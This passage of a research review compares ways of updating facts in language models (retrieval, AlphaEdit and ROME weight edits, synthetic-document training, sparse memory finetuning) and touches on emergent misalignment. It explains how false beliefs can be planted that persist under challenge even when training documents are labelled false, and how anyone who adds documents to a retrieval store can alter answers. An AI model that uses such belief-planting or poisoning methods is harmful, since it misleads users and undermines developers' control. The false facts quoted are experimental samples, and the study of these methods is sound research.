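A mix-up between models may explain the conflict. The all-layer results for 100 and 1,000 edits, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to those they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. Llama-2's all-layer results after 100 edits were between 48% and 66%, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Compared with those results, freezing the edited layers preserved somewhat more edits (72%), as Wen and Zhang found.

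## Do other ways of updating facts have fewer side effects?

Retrieval looks up new facts and puts them into the prompt. It disturbed models less than weight editors did in the main benchmark that compares them, but answers took about twice as long. Training on thousands of synthetic documents makes a model use a new fact far more consistently than AlphaEdit does, but the model tends to mention the fact where it doesn't belong. Sparse memory fine-tuning causes much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, though the evidence comes from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The main experiments on all three alternatives measure knowledge and abilities, not refusals or bias.

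### Retrieval compared with weight edits

Ren and colleagues compared methods that edit a model's weights with a retrieval method called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). SCR leaves the weights unchanged and stores each new fact as text. When a question arrives, it searches the stored facts, filters the results, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

The benchmark uses four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. Its edits are false facts from ZsRE and a Wikidata-based set, and events from ELKEN. After a sequence of edits, the models wrote free-form answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each meant the same as the reference answer. These judgments matched human ones in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

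The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the ZsRE edits, of which there were about 1,300, judging by the percentages.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| WISE (side memory) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
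| GRACE (lookup table) | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit was by far the best of the weight editors, but SCR beat it on every measure. The gap was widest on portability, which is expected because SCR puts the new fact in the prompt.

AlphaEdit's locality score makes the damage look greater than it was. The judge compared answers with the reference answers, and the unedited model got only 14.3% of them right. AlphaEdit therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about two fifths, not by the nine tenths that the score alone suggests. The loss was larger on the other two datasets, as this table of locality scores for the same model shows.

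| | Unedited | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 14.3 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Wikidata-based false facts | 30.2 | 1.3 | 28.4 |
| ELKEN events | 56.7 | 20.0 | 50.9 |

SCR has side effects too. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it lowered locality on the Wikidata-based facts from 29.7% to 11.6%. The search may have returned false statements about similar subjects, which the model then used to answer unrelated questions.

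A stricter test measured the share of unrelated answers that stayed identical, token for token, after sequential edits. That share was 1.3% for AlphaEdit, 46.0% for SCR, 67.2% for WISE and 100% for GRACE. SCR is therefore not the best method for keeping unrelated answers unchanged, although the test also penalizes harmless changes of wording. WISE and GRACE score higher partly because they rarely take effect. On Llama-3.1, WISE inserted hardly any of the new facts, and GRACE recognized almost no paraphrases.

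The benchmark leaves out the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT and the best fine-tuning methods, which kept working through thousands of edits in other experiments, so it doesn't show that retrieval beats every weight editor. AlphaEdit's result also depends on its settings. In a separate test on Llama-3.1, lowering the strength of one penalty from 10 to 1 reduced AlphaEdit's efficacy on ZsRE from 66.7% to 37.2%.

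#### Adding retrieval to an edited model

Ren and colleagues also gave edited models the same search results that SCR uses. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the changed weights, because the model has the new fact in its prompt with or without editing. The table gives portability on ZsRE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Edits | SCR, original weights | SCR, weights edited with AlphaEdit |
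|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.9 | 43.6 |
| 100 | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| 500 | 47.6 | 42.5 |
| 1,000 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| All | 46.4 | 26.8 |

Efficacy was nearly the same with both sets of weights. After all the edits, the model could still repeat a fact from its prompt but was much worse at drawing conclusions from it. This fits Anand's finding that edited models make poorer use of retrieved documents. A developer who already uses retrieval would gain nothing here by also writing the facts into the weights with AlphaEdit.

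#### Speed

With 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds to produce a 50-token answer, compared with 0.83 seconds for the model edited with AlphaEdit. Adding a fact to SCR's store takes almost no time, while each AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds. AlphaEdit therefore saves time overall once the model has answered about 15 questions per edit, which a busy service would do almost immediately.

A larger store barely slows SCR down, but it makes the right fact harder to find. Efficacy fell from 95.0% with 100 facts to 84.8% with 1,000. In another test with 1,000 facts, adding five search results to the prompt instead of one raised efficacy from 76% to 91%, so the search probably caused many of the failures.

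### What retrieval doesn't protect against

When the search returns nothing, the model gets the same prompt as before and gives the same answer, so a developer's earlier test results on refusals and bias still apply to those prompts. They may not apply when the search adds text, and the benchmark has no results on refusals or bias with SCR.

Retrieval also can't separate true documents from false ones. The ZsRE edits are false, so SCR's 84.4% is also the rate at which the model repeated a falsehood from its document store. Anyone who can add documents to that store can alter the model's answers without changing its weights.

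Errors are easier to correct with retrieval, though. A developer can read the stored documents, and deleting one removes its influence on later answers. A developer can't reliably undo a weight edit without the original weights.

### Edits in reasoning models

A reasoning model has more chances to contradict an edit because it writes out a chain of thought before its final answer. Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 ZsRE edits. After all 100 edits, the model gave the new answer for 46% of the facts with AlphaEdit, 1% with ROME and 90% with SCR. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, gave the new answer for 84% of the facts after 200 AlphaEdit edits.

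General damage doesn't explain AlphaEdit's low score. The reasoning model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, the average fell to 50.7% after ten edits and to zero after 100.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought often brings back outdated knowledge. They don't say how often, and their four worked examples go wrong in different ways:

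- An edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model began with Hornax, then reasoned its way back to Hercules, the original and correct answer.
- An edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles. The model began with Dagobert, rejected him, and settled on Clovis I. In Greek myth, the father is Oedipus, so the old fact did not return. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, and the edit seems to have moved Eteocles into their world.
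- An edit made the Persian king Darius III the spouse of Atreus. The model noticed that Atreus is a Greek name and concluded that no historical record supports the marriage.
- An edit gave Kanye West a child called William Walker Scranton. The model lost track of the question and invented a film role for West.

In the first and third cases, editing failed, but the model's behavior was arguably good because the edits were false and it detected the contradiction. The same behavior would be a fault if the edit were a true update. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in the weights. A long chain of thought may therefore reach it by a route that avoids the edit.

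The second and fourth cases are more worrying because the model replaced the edited answer with something new and false. A test that checks only whether the edited answer appears would record all four as the same failure.

### Training on synthetic documents

Another way to teach a model a fact is to train it on many documents that take the fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to find out whether a model only repeats a new fact or treats it like something it learned in its original training.

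The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model uses it to write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and revises each one once. The researchers then fine-tune the chat model with LoRA on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost between $16 and $80 to generate, depending on the model that writes them.

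The 24 test facts were all false but varied in plausibility. The most plausible were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The least plausible included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

#### How deeply the model adopts the fact

One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They didn't ask for the baking temperature directly, but a model that had adopted the false fact should use it in all three tasks.

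Models trained on synthetic documents usually adopted the new fact, except when it was among the least plausible. Models given the fact in their prompt also usually adopted it. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, and they often picked up one aspect of a fact without the rest. Making more edits for each claim, with different wordings, did not consistently improve the results.

When the researchers told each model that it had been taught something false and asked it to answer from first principles, the prompted model often dropped the fact, while the trained model usually kept it. The trained model also held its position through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B changed its position during its chain of thought in at most about 10% of cases.

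AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it stores each fact as a short link between a subject and an object, and the facts here were detailed stories. The researchers had to break each story into single sentences. If a sentence left out the context, the model couldn't connect it with the others, and if it included too much context, the edit attached to the wrong words. The comparison is good evidence that AlphaEdit handles complex updates badly, which agrees with its results on ELKEN events. It is weaker evidence about single facts, such as the name of a football coach.

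#### Side effects of the training

Training on so many documents about one topic makes the model bring that topic up too often, which Slocum and colleagues call increased salience. One model had learned a false account of how the drug Relyvrio was approved. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. It also worked the drug's trial results into advice on writing a novel.

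The effect also appears inside the model. When the researchers ran a trained model and the original on ordinary web text unrelated to the new fact, the average difference between their internal states still carried information about that fact.

Mixing in the web pages during training reduced the problem. So did starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to produce, because the model then learned to bring up the topic mainly after seeing the tag. With both changes, the model still mentioned the topic somewhat more than the original model did. Using fewer documents also helped, but the model then adopted the fact less fully.

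This resembles the "loud facts" that ROME creates, except that a model trained on synthetic documents can bring up the subject unprompted. A locality test of short factual questions would probably miss this, because the problem appears in longer, open-ended answers.

#### False training documents

Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to every synthetic document stating that it was false and meant to mislead a language model. The model still adopted the more plausible facts almost as fully, and adoption fell only for the least plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still worked. Attributing the claims to respected institutions, or removing all signs of credibility, also made little difference.

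This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to keep a model up to date. The model can learn false claims from a training document even if the document is labeled false, and it will then keep supporting them when challenged. With retrieval, the same document would mislead the model only when the search returned it, and a user's challenge would be more likely to expose the error.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

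In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) changed the model's design so that different texts share fewer weights. They replaced the middle feed-forward layer of a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters with a memory of one million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer uses only the slots whose keys match best, 32 for each of four lookups.

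Some slots serve many kinds of text, so training every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score and train only the 500 highest-scoring ones at each step. The score for slot *i* is

(*c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*j*)) × log((|B| + 1) / (*n*(*i*) + 1)).

Here, *c*(*i*) counts how often the new text uses the slot, and the sum covers all slots. |B| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the experiments), and *n*(*i*) is the number of those batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 batches use a slot, the logarithm is zero and the slot won't rank among the top 500, however often the new text uses it. If only nine batches use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Like C in ROME's formula, the score protects what ordinary text uses, but it does this by leaving the busiest slots out of the update entirely.

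Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one after another, and measured forgetting on a different set of questions, NaturalQuestions. The NaturalQuestions score rises when the model gives more of the right answer and falls when it adds other words.

| Method | Fall in the NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

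The three methods learned the new facts about equally well. The losses in the table are relative to a low starting point, since a barely trained version of the ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1. They also depend on the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, and the table uses the one that worked best for each method. When LoRA used the same simple optimizer as sparse memory fine-tuning, its score fell only to about 0.09, a loss of roughly a third, but it also learned less. Sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when every method used the same optimizer, so its advantage is real but probably smaller than the table suggests.

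A developer can't apply this method directly to an ordinary transformer, which has no memory slots. Gupta, Shah and colleagues added memory layers to an existing chat model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and trained it on medical exam questions (*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, 2026). Its exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about one point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but caused clear losses on both measures.

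Neither experiment tested refusals. Safety training may depend on slots that ordinary web text rarely uses, in which case the score would not protect them. One remedy, similar to SAME's wider projection, would be to add harmful requests and the model's refusals to the sample of ordinary text.

### Can narrow training change a model's character?

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the training topic. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI links it to an internal feature that represents a misaligned persona, or type of character.

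*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the more often a fine-tuned model shows a behavior in the area it was trained on, the more often it shows that behavior elsewhere. The relationship is nearly linear after a standard transformation of the percentages. When training changed the full model, adjusting the training settings or adding regularization generally couldn't limit the spread without also limiting what the model learned. But confining the changes to later layers reduced harmful spread once the model had learned the target behavior well.

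The training data in both studies contained something wrong or undesirable, such as bad code or unsafe advice, so the studies don't establish that a set of individually harmless facts would have the same effect. This matters for fact updates because a developer can screen out bad advice much more easily than it can predict what a model will infer from a thousand acceptable facts together.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit cause such character shifts. The closest evidence is the refusal experiment, in which a few harmful edits had much more effect than a thousand harmless ones. Fact edits might cause weaker shifts than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning makes whole passages more likely, including their tone and the kind of person who would write them, while a fact edit attaches one new answer to one subject. But ROME and MEMIT change early or middle layers,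 so they wouldn't have the protection that comes from changing only later layers.

A simple, direct test would be to write the same narrow set of facts into one copy of a model with MEMIT and into another by fine-tuning, then ask both copies open-ended questions on unrelated topics.

### Model size and use in deployed systems

In the largest locate-and-edit experiment described here, Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit on a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured whether the model adopted the new facts but didn't test whether it still refused harmful requests. The refusal tests covered edited models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the tests of how edited models weigh evidence covered models of up to 7 billion.

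Synthetic training has been tested on a wider range of models. Among open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones adopted the new facts at least as fully as smaller ones. A version that used synthetic conversations instead of documents also worked on GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025, through the company's fine-tuning service. Outsiders can't run ROME or MEMIT on GPT-4.1 because both methods need direct access to the model's weights.

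None of these studies examines a product updated by its developer with a locate-and-edit method, so they don't show whether any developer does this. Users would have trouble telling, because a fact edited into the weights looks the same in an answer as one from ordinary training or from a document in a hidden prompt.
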